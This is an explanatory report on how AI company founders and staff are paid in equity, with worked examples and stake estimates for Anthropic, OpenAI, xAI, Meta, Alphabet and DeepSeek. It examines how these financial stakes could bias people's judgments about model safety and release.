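# Equity stakes and personal financial incentives of AI company founders and staff

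## How does being paid in shares work at an AI company?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that build the most capable AI models pay their staff partly in equity, which is a share in the ownership of a company or a right whose value follows the share price. Some of the people who hold equity also judge how dangerous the company's models are. They design the tests, read the results, and advise or decide on whether a model is safe enough to release. If they find that a model is too dangerous, they may delay the product that gives their shares value. This is a conflict of interest, because their private gain could bias the judgment their role requires. The conflict exists even if it doesn't affect anyone's judgment, and people who have studied the AI companies disagree about whether it does.

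When Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026).

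### What employees receive

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. If that price is $100 and the share later sells for $300, the employee can buy at $100, sell at $300 and keep the difference. If the share drops to $90, the employee gains nothing by using the option. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions, usually working at the company for a set period. The employee pays nothing for it, so an RSU still has some value if the share price falls.

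For years, OpenAI paid employees with a third instrument of its own, the profit participation unit. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* (Victor and Woo) describes these units as essentially rights to the company's future profits. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the returns of investors and employees, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. People who joined earlier had higher caps, according to a speaker in a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme. With a cap of ten times, for example, an employee with a $2 million grant could collect at most $20 million, and would gain nothing from further growth after reaching that ceiling.

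OpenAI removed this ceiling when it reorganised in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders now own the same traditional stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value. Newer grants are restricted stock units (RSUs), which may be taxed differently from the old units. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide, says the old units were usually taxed as capital gains when sold, while RSUs may be taxed as ordinary income as soon as the holder has a chance to sell. It adds that employees often have to sell some of the shares to pay the tax.

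Shares can carry voting rights as well as financial value, though a company can separate the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes a special class of stock for employees that carries votes on a few matters but no claim on the company's wealth.

Employees come to own a share grant in instalments, commonly over four years, through a process called vesting. Most startups add a cliff, an initial period of employment in which nothing vests. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the usual pattern, in which the first quarter of the grant vests after one year and anyone who leaves earlier gets none of it. Startups have used the cliff for decades to retain new staff.

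Competition for researchers has led some AI companies to shorten or abolish the vesting cliff, the period employees must work before receiving their first shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, and that Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change between those dates. Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks at work without fear of being dismissed before they received their first shares.

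### Turning shares into money

Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. No exchange lists them, and the company usually restricts whom the owner may sell to. The main way to sell them is a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell shares to investors or to the company itself, at a price and under rules set by the organisers. In the sale that OpenAI arranged with the Japanese investor SoftBank in 2024, the price was $210 a share, only people who had received their equity more than two years earlier could take part, and each could sell up to $10 million, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024). In 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

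The company decides when a sale happens, who can sell and how much, so an employee cannot count on any particular sale. In at least two early OpenAI tenders, the limit was $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff, according to Newsio (2024), though OpenAI later promised to treat the two groups alike.

An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, and it gives the shares a public price at which anyone can trade. Most of the shares sold are usually new ones, issued to raise money for the company. Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. The company was selling about 956 million of them, and existing holders were selling the other 24 million.

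The banks that run an IPO ask existing shareholders to sign lock-up agreements, promising not to sell for a set time, because they might swamp the market if they could all sell on the first day. But MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic's lock-up left non-founder directors, officers, and current and former staff free to sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. Up to 303 million more can be sold from December 15, the same number from January 5, and further blocks over the following year. Shareholders who have to wait can lose money if the price falls. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, about a fifth lower.

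### One employee's grant

Ruth, a hypothetical safety researcher, works to find, measure or reduce the dangers of her company's models. She joins a private AI company that investors value at $100 billion, or one billion shares at $100 each. The company grants her 20,000 RSUs, worth $2 million, which vest over four years with a one-year cliff. She receives 5,000 at the end of the first year, then 1,250 every three months. Her grant is not extravagant for the industry, since OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per worker, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026).

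Two years later, 10,000 of Ruth's units have vested, and new investors value the company at $300 billion. If the number of shares hasn't changed, each is worth $300, and her grant has grown from $2 million to $6 million, half of it vested. At that price, she receives another $375,000 in shares for every quarter she stays. Companies normally issue new shares when they raise money, though, which dilutes the old ones. With a fifth more shares, the same valuation would give a price of $250.

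The company now holds a tender offer at $300 a share and lets each person sell up to $1.5 million worth. Ruth sells 5,000 shares. She keeps 5,000 vested shares she cannot sell and 10,000 unvested units, together worth $4.5 million on paper. The sale has made her comfortable, but three quarters of her grant still depends on how well the company does. If the price fell by a third, she would lose $1.5 million on paper, as much as she received from the sale before tax.

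She could lose the whole grant by leaving early. If the valuation had tripled within her first year and she had resigned after eleven months, one month before the cliff, she would have received nothing from the grant. Staying another month would have given her 5,000 shares worth $1.5 million. With monthly vesting and no cliff, she would have kept eleven forty-eighths of the grant, worth about $1.4 million, and the twelfth month would have added only about $125,000. The date of a resignation therefore matters much less without a cliff. Unvested units still give her a reason to stay, because she forfeits them under either arrangement when she leaves.

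### Why a pause could lower the price

A share's price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn in later years. In the simplest textbook model, profits grow forever at a steady yearly rate *g*, and investors demand a yearly return *r*. The company's value is then next year's profit divided by (*r* − *g*). With *r* at 10% and *g* at 8%, the company is worth 50 times next year's profit. If investors come to expect 6% growth instead, it is worth 25 times next year's profit, so its value halves even though that profit hasn't changed. No AI company grows at a steady rate, so the formula shows only the direction of the effect and how large it can be.

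Share prices in the industry are very high relative to current earnings. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Its revenue was then running at $47 billion a year, according to *Anthropic’s confidential S-1 signals summer AI IPO race could heat up fast* (Garfinkle, 2026), so investors were paying about twenty times annual revenue, before any costs. The ratio was similar at the IPO, when the company was valued at $1.5 trillion and had quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, which is about 22 times annualized revenue. (The 13.4 billion shares outstanding are worth only $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The higher figure presumably includes shares not yet issued to holders of options, RSUs and convertible notes.) Without growth, a buyer at these prices would wait decades to earn the money back.

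Investors expect much of that growth to come from stronger models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core plan as using AI to develop better AI faster, and notes that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. He also reports that prediction-market traders' valuation of the company fell by about 4% on the news that revenue had grown by 45% in the third quarter. He thinks the fall was that small because traders already knew that Anthropic's models had lost ground to competitors' models.

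A pause, meaning a temporary stop to training or releasing stronger models, would reduce the growth on which these prices are based, by an amount that depends on who pauses. If every company stopped for a year and then resumed from the same point, the investor in the textbook model would receive the same profits a year late, which at a 10% return lowers their value by about 9%. The true loss would be smaller because the old models would keep earning money during the pause. If only one company stopped, its customers could move to a rival's newer model and might never return, so a simple discount for the delay would not account for its full loss.

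During either kind of pause, subscribers and businesses could keep paying for the existing models, and the company would spend less on training and still have its cash. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the IPO. But the company would also have bills that only make sense if it grows, and he puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Shareholders can also lose money if a company doesn't pause. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and that the resulting incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation could hurt the business. A pause that prevented a serious accident might therefore protect the share price. The price may also already reflect some expected caution. Anthropic is a public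 benefit corporation, which must legally balance profit against a stated public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could discount the stock for that reason. On balance, shareholders would usually have more to lose than gain from a pause, but the size of the loss is uncertain, and in some cases they might gain.

### How a stake could affect a judgment about safety

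Ruth's stake is everything she could gain or lose financially depending on how the company does, through equity or otherwise. If she has tested a new model and her colleagues are waiting for her opinion on whether to release it, her stake could affect the outcome in three ways.

She might see the danger as clearly as an outsider would but knowingly accept more of it because a release would make her richer.

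Her shares might bias her belief itself. She might read ambiguous test results as reassuring and sincerely conclude that the model is safe, without noticing that she would have looked harder if she had owned no shares.

An employee might believe that a model is dangerous and want the company to hold it back, but keep silent for fear of losing her job and her unvested shares. Her colleagues would then make the release decision without her warning.

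## How much do founders and chief executives stand to gain?

The founders of the leading AI companies own far more than a researcher like Ruth ever will. A founder's share of the company's value determines how much the founder gains or loses when the share price moves. That share can differ widely from the founder's voting control, the power to decide shareholder votes, which determines how much say the founder has over what the company does.

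Each figure below is the paper value of a holding on a stated date. A private company's share price changes only when someone buys its shares, and a founder who tried to sell everything at once would push the price down, even if the company were publicly traded.

### Anthropic's seven co-founders

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in January 2021 and split the new company almost equally. Anthropic published their holdings, as of September 30, 2026, in the S-1 it filed on October 26. In *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) valued the holdings at $58.90 a share, the price investors had paid in the last private funding round that spring. Lichtenberg also valued them at a higher price, which assumed that Anthropic would list at about $2 trillion, as Wall Street then expected.

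| Co-founder | Role | Shares (millions) | Value at $58.90 a share | Value at a $2 trillion listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 | $14.4 billion | $28.8 billion |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | 242.9 | $14.3 billion | $28.7 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 | $14.3 billion | $28.6 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 | $14.3 billion | $28.6 billion |
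| Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board | 241.4 | $14.2 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 | $14.2 billion | $28.4 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 | $13.7 billion | $27.4 billion |

The S-1 did not give the total number of shares, so Lichtenberg calculated it. Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares into a public benefit fund and said they made up 5% of the company, counting shares it had not yet issued. That implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares. Each founder owned about 1.4% of them, and the seven together owned roughly 10%.

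A month earlier, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* had put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, citing a report in The Information. That is consistent with the 240 million shares, since about 12.4 billion existed before the IPO. By either figure, his stake is one of the smallest that any founder and chief executive has held when their company went public in recent decades.

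The values in the table are probably a little too high. Each founder's total includes about 2.8 million options and RSUs, and the values don't subtract the cost of exercising the options. The investors who paid $58.90 received preferred stock, which carries rights that the founders' ordinary shares lack. The table leaves out 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei has moved into charitable accounts. He no longer owns them but still votes them.

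An eighth person, Benjamin Mann, has been at Anthropic since it began, and people often call him a co-founder. He does not appear in the ownership table, so the public doesn't know how much of the company he owns.

Anthropic has since gone public, and each of its seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares at the IPO price of $83, for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Dario Amodei sold only about 1.4% of his shares. Each founder kept about 237 million shares, or roughly 1.3% of the company after Anthropic issued new shares in the IPO.

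The value of those 237 million shares has moved a great deal since then:

| Date (2026) | Share price | Value of one founder's remaining shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, IPO price | $83.00 | $19.7 billion |
| November 19, first public trade | $111.50 | $26.4 billion |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | $19.4 billion |
| December 3, during trading | $122.14 | $28.9 billion |

ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), a French market report, gives the last price, which valued the whole company at nearly $2.2 trillion two weeks after the listing. The founders were therefore about as rich as the highest pre-listing estimates had suggested.

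At the December price, a 1% change in Anthropic's shares makes each founder about $290 million richer or poorer, which is more than each of them received in the IPO. In the textbook model of the previous section, a one-year pause by every company lowered the value of a share by about 9%. For one founder, that would be a loss of about $2.6 billion, from a holding that would still be worth $26 billion afterwards. (The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though the pledge does not bind them legally.)

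Under the lock-up, the founders cannot sell again until about 180 days after the debut, in May 2027, when they can sell 29% of their shares. At the December price, those shares would bring each founder about $8.4 billion. If they planned to sell then, a decision that lowered the share price in spring 2027 could reduce the cash they receive as well as their paper wealth.

### One share with half the votes

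The founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, so they could easily lose a shareholder vote if every share carried one vote. Anthropic prevented this by creating a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Anthropic states on the cover of its S-1 that this share has no economic rights, so its holder receives no dividends and no proceeds from a sale of the company. The share belongs to a holding company whose only members are the seven co-founders.

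According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders decide together how to cast the Class F share's votes. If most of them can't agree, the votes divide in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares, which the public can buy. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the 50.1%. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to the holding company for 90 days.

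Suppose that Class A shareholders oppose a proposal by 90% to 10%. If the founders agree to support it, they cast 50.1% of all votes in favour and Class A supporters add another 5%, so the proposal passes with 55%. If the founders are deadlocked, the Class F votes also divide 90 to 10 against it, and the proposal fails.

The founders can block or pass what comes before the shareholders, but they can't use the Class F share to replace most of the directors who supervise them. An independent trust elects the majority of the board, and the share helps to elect only a minority.

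Founders of other companies have long used special shares to keep control, and the practice has become more common. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic's version is unusual because the founders' votes don't depend on how much stock they keep. A founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have the same say over the Class F vote.

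This means that Anthropic's founders don't need large holdings to protect the company's mission from outside investors, which weakens one possible defence of such holdings. It also means that if the founders' wealth did bias their judgment, other shareholders could not outvote them. Those shareholders would have to rely on the directors whom the trust elects, on regulators, or on the founders' willingness to disagree with each other.

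### Greg Brockman's $30 billion

OpenAI is still private and has not published an ownership table, so the best figure for one of its founders, Greg Brockman, comes from his court testimony. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, along with Brockman, its president, and Sam Altman, its chief executive. He accused the two men of abandoning the charity's purpose to enrich themselves. On May 4, 2026, Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had never invested his own money, as reported in the Associated Press's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Investors then valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so he owned about 3.5% of it, more than twice the share of any Anthropic founder.

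Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, based much of his questioning on a journal Brockman kept in 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money. One idea was a for-profit company that could attract investors and give staff a share in its success. That August, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

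Brockman testified that a billion dollars would have made all the hard work worthwhile. Molo pointed out that Brockman had ended up with thirty times as much, and asked whether he had given the extra $29 billion back to the nonprofit. Brockman eventually conceded that he had not, according to Local News Matters, a California news service.

"Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission," Brockman testified (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake*, 2026). He added that when he received his stake in 2018, there was no sign that OpenAI would ever succeed financially. He also argued that the nonprofit had benefited from the arrangement, since its stake in the for-profit company was worth as much as $200 billion.

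Brockman's journal is better evidence than most accounts of a founder's motives, because he wrote it privately, at the time, with no lawsuit in prospect. It shows that he was thinking about his own wealth while the founders were choosing a structure for the company, but not that money decided the choice. OpenAI needed very expensive computing power, which was a reason to want outside investors whether or not Brockman hoped to get rich. His testimony that pay came second is weaker evidence, since he was a defendant describing his own motives nine years later.

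Brockman's $30 billion stake in OpenAI could affect what he decides now, since he would lose about $3 billion if the company's value fell by a tenth. It can't explain what he did in 2017, because he didn't have it then and had no good reason to expect it.

Brockman also had a financial tie to Altman. In 2017, Altman gave him a stake, then worth $10 million, in the family office that manages Altman's personal investments. Musk's financial manager, Jared Birchall, warned Musk by email that the stake might make Brockman feel "greater allegiance to Sam." Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." These details come from Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Brockman also disclosed that he owned shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, at various times when OpenAI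 was discussing whether to buy the company. OpenAI has since committed to spending heavily on Cerebras chips.

The trial ended without a ruling on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit or unjustly enriched themselves. On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the jury and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the deadline expired was a question of fact, and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer.

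### Sam Altman, who owns no shares in OpenAI

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, one of the most valuable private companies in the world, but holds no direct equity in it. He told Vanity Fair in September 2026 that he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure", through an old investment in the startup investor Y Combinator. Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that Altman now regards taking no stock as a mistake. He found that it made people trust him less, because most people don't think about money that way.

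Altman said in the same interview that money used to motivate him strongly and that there was nothing more he wanted to buy. When asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and then spoke of having the most interesting and influential job in the world. Someone with no shares can evidently still have strong personal reasons to keep building.

Altman also has a financial stake in OpenAI's growth through other companies. His holdings in firms that deal with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. The largest is in Helion Energy, a startup trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. AI data centres need a lot of power, so a fusion company would benefit from having OpenAI as a customer or investor.

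Altman put $375 million into Helion in 2021. He later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it, according to press reports cited by the US House Oversight Committee (2026). The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. A higher price would have benefited Altman as a shareholder at OpenAI's expense.

In March 2026, Altman stepped down from Helion's board because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together. He also recused himself from the talks and from the decision on a deal. Recusal keeps an executive from negotiating for both sides, but his subordinates still know what he owns and what he would like to happen. The committee cited reports that the proposal unnerved some OpenAI employees, who avoided a chat channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their comments might end up in court.

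The committee's chairman, James Comer, wrote to Altman about these matters on May 8. He asked for a briefing and all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, by May 22. He also asked about an audit committee that OpenAI's board had set up to review such conflicts after it dismissed and rehired Altman in 2023. OpenAI had not disclosed any details of the audit committee's work. Comer's letter opened an inquiry and was based on press reports and trial testimony, so it is not a finding that Altman did anything wrong.

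These investments make it harder to use Altman as a test of whether equity affects how much risk chief executives take. He would lose money if OpenAI stopped growing and bought less power and fewer chips, so even if he takes the same risks as chief executives who own billions in stock, that wouldn't show that stock makes no difference. His outside stake is smaller than Brockman's stake in OpenAI, though, and its value depends less on OpenAI, since suppliers can find other customers.

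### Elon Musk

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, in a merger that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Before the merger, SpaceX had told the US communications regulator that Musk held about 42% of its equity and 79% of its votes. If his share of the equity stayed about the same, his holding was worth over $500 billion at that valuation, more than three times what all seven Anthropic founders owned together after their IPO. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its own IPO in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Rockets and satellite internet account for much of SpaceX's value, so an AI pause would affect a smaller part of Musk's fortune than of the Anthropic founders'.

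Musk also has a pay award at Tesla, his car company, that depends partly on AI. Shareholders approved it in November 2025. It could give him up to 12% of Tesla in twelve equal parts. To earn each part, he must meet one operating target and raise Tesla's market value to a set level, which ranges from $2 trillion for the first part to $8.5 trillion for the last. The operating targets include delivering a million humanoid robots, putting a million self-driving taxis into service and selling ten million subscriptions to Tesla's driving software. Other targets concern only profit, so he could earn much of the award without meeting the AI targets. The full award would be worth about $1 trillion at the highest valuation.

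Musk told Tesla's investors in October 2025 that he wanted the extra votes more than the money, so that he would keep a strong influence over the company's robots. Whatever his motive, the award would still pay him for getting AI products to market.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk at the OpenAI trial, said that the economic value of highly capable AI gives companies an enormous incentive to be first, and that safety may become secondary. On cross-examination, a lawyer asked whether the incentive would also apply to Musk if Tesla was building such a system, and Russell said it would.

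### Meta, Google and DeepSeek

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, owns a much larger part of his company than any Anthropic founder owns of Anthropic. He holds about 343 million shares with ten votes each. In 2025, these shares gave him nearly 14% of Meta's value and 61% of its votes, enough to win any ordinary shareholder vote alone. His shares were worth about $226 billion at the end of that year, when a Meta share cost about $660. Most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, which would continue if the company paused development of new models. A pause would therefore threaten Zuckerberg's wealth less than that of founders whose companies sell little except AI.

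Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, also hold shares with ten votes each. In 2025 they together had about 52% of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Estimates of their fortunes imply that they own roughly 12% of Alphabet by value, a stake that would have been worth about $450 billion at the end of 2025. Neither is its chief executive, but when they agree they can outvote all the other shareholders. They also profit when Anthropic, a competitor, does well, because Google is one of its largest shareholders. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic were together worth about $316 billion the day after the IPO began trading. The seven founders' shares were worth $142 billion in total.

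Much less is known about the leaders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so its founders, including Demis Hassabis, no longer own a separate company whose value depends only on AI. Google can still pay them in Alphabet stock. US rules require a listed company to publish the holdings of its directors and a few of its most senior executives, but Alphabet did not include DeepMind's leaders in that group in 2025, so outsiders cannot tell how much money a delayed model would cost those leaders.

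Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek, had the most concentrated ownership. He financed DeepSeek largely from his hedge fund instead of selling shares to outside investors, and in early 2025 he controlled about 84% of it, according to Chinese company records. With so few outside buyers, DeepSeek had no reliable price, and estimates of its value at the time ranged from about $1 billion to more than $150 billion. Liang's stake could therefore have been worth less than Brockman's or several times as much.

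### Value and votes compared

The figures in this table come from different dates, and companies count their shares in different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Holder and company | Share of value | Share of votes | Value of the holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, Anthropic | About 9% after the IPO | 50.1% through the Class F share, plus the votes of their own Class A shares | $142 billion (November 20, 2026, at about $85 a share) |
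| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | About 1.3% | One of seven voices over the Class F share | $28.9 billion (December 3, 2026, at $122.14 a share) |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | About 3.5% | Not public; a nonprofit governs the company | Nearly $30 billion (May 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No direct equity | None from direct shareholdings | Over $2 billion in firms that deal with OpenAI (2026) |
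| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | About 42% before the merger | About 79% before the merger | Over $500 billion (February 2026, at $1.25 trillion, if his share stayed the same) |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About 14% | About 61% | $226 billion (end of 2025, at about $660 a share) |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Alphabet | Roughly 12% | About 52% | About $450 billion (end of 2025, at about $3.8 trillion) |
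| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | About 84% | A controlling majority | Between about $1 billion and over $120 billion (early 2025) |

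## How much do employees stand to gain?

Almost every employee of Anthropic owns far less than any of its seven founders, but the employees as a group own more. On the day the company went public, they held options and RSUs covering 2.8 billion shares. At the IPO price of $83, those shares were worth $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The shares the founders kept were worth about $138 billion at the same price.

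### What a typical employee owns

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so the $232.5 billion in holdings averaged $43.9 million per employee. Employees can't collect all of that, because they have to pay an average of $2.91 for each share they buy with an option, or $5.2 billion in total, and they also owe tax. More than a third of the $232.5 billion, an average of $16 million per employee, consists of RSUs that had not vested by the first day of trading.

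Most employees own much less than the average. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. CNBC estimates that at least 400 people hold more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). If about 2,800 employees do hold more than $10 million, the typical employee has around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The other 2,500 would together own at most $25 billion, about a tenth of the total. Anthropic published only the totals, so all these figures for individuals are estimates.

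OpenAI's average of $1.5 million per worker is the accounting value of one year's stock pay, while the Anthropic average is what several years of grants were worth after the share price had risen sharply.

Salaries are smaller than equity awards. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 a year plus equity for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks from its models. Someone with that salary and only the average amount of stock would receive about 73% of their pay in equity. A junior employee with the same stock and a lower salary would receive an even higher proportion in equity.

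### Early and recent hires

Suppose that Omar joined Anthropic in its early years and received options on $2 million worth of shares, at the average exercise price of $2.91 per share. Suppose also that Lena joined in the spring of 2026 and received $2 million worth of RSUs, at the $58.90 per share that investors were then paying.

| | Omar, early hire | Lena, recent hire |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Options on 687,000 shares | 34,000 RSUs |
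| Value of the shares when granted | $2 million | $2 million |
| Value of the holding at $83 a share | $55 million | $2.8 million |
| Gain if the price then rises 10% | $5.7 million | $280,000 |
| Value if the price instead falls by half | $26.5 million | $1.4 million |

The same 10% rise earns Omar twenty times as much as Lena, because the same $2 million covered twenty times as many shares when he joined. Their percentage gains are nearly equal. Omar's options are worth $80.09 each after subtracting the exercise price, so an $8.30 rise in the share price adds 10.4% to their value. Lena's RSUs gain exactly 10%. If she had options with an exercise price of $58.90 instead, each would be worth $24.10, and the same rise would add 34%. Paying recent hires in RSUs instead of options therefore makes their wealth less sensitive to the share price.

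Omar stands to gain or lose far more than Lena from changes in the share price. His options have all vested, so he could resign and keep the gain, though he would have to pay $2 million to buy the shares. Lena would lose more by resigning because she would forfeit all her unvested units.

### The employee share sales

Anthropic's staff can now sell their shares on a stock exchange. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and that another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Before the IPO, they depended on tender offers, as OpenAI's staff still do.

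| Sale | Valuation of the company | Shares sold | Buyer | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | SoftBank | Current and former staff who received their equity over two years earlier |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Outside investors | Current and former staff who had held shares for two years |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $350 billion | Less than planned, from a target of $5–6 billion | Outside investors | Current and former staff with at least a year's service |
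| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | OpenAI | Current and former staff |

About 400 people were eligible for the 2024 sale, according to Goldman. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that more than 600 people sold shares in October 2025 and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the money, and the others averaged roughly $8 million each.

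Reports conflict on OpenAI's valuation in that sale. Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* gives about $400 billion, a figure that began to circulate in May 2026 in coverage based on the Journal's article. Reports from the week of the sale are more reliable on this point, and they agree on $500 billion. They include Bloomberg's *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) and a Reuters report carried by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale* (2025).

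OpenAI could afford to buy employees' shares itself in August 2026 because it had raised $122 billion in March, according to 赵's *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*.

Anthropic's employee share sale took about two months to arrange. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described the plan in early February, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* gave the target and terms. According to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), the sale closed in the week of April 7, and several investors got fewer shares than they wanted because employees offered too few.

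OpenAI's staff had also sold less than they were allowed to. In October 2025 the company was willing to let them sell $10.3 billion of shares, but they sold $6.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025). Staff reportedly took this as a sign of confidence in the company. That is plausible, but some holders may have wanted to postpone a tax bill or may already have had all the cash they needed.

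Employees who kept their shares did well at both companies. By August 2026, OpenAI's valuation had risen from $500 billion to $852 billion. Excluding the $122 billion of new investment, that is a rise of about 46%, so an employee who kept $1 million of shares would have had roughly $1.46 million. Anthropic's staff gained more in less time. In May, only weeks after its tender, the company raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. Even after allowing for newly issued shares, the share price had more than doubled.

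Employees who decline to sell their shares are betting their own money on the company's growth. The size of their stake is therefore partly a choice, and those who most expect the company to succeed will tend to end up with the largest stakes. If these employees are later more relaxed about releasing models, their shares may not be the cause. They may have kept the shares because they were already optimistic.

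### The hiring contest

In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other laboratories for a new "superintelligence" team. Ghaffary reports that it offered pay packages of at least $100 million. Spread over four years, $100 million is $25 million a year, nearly seventeen times OpenAI's average stock pay. Meta made these offers to a few people, but other companies were bidding for the same researchers. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) names Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Project Prometheus, an AI venture backed by Jeff Bezos.

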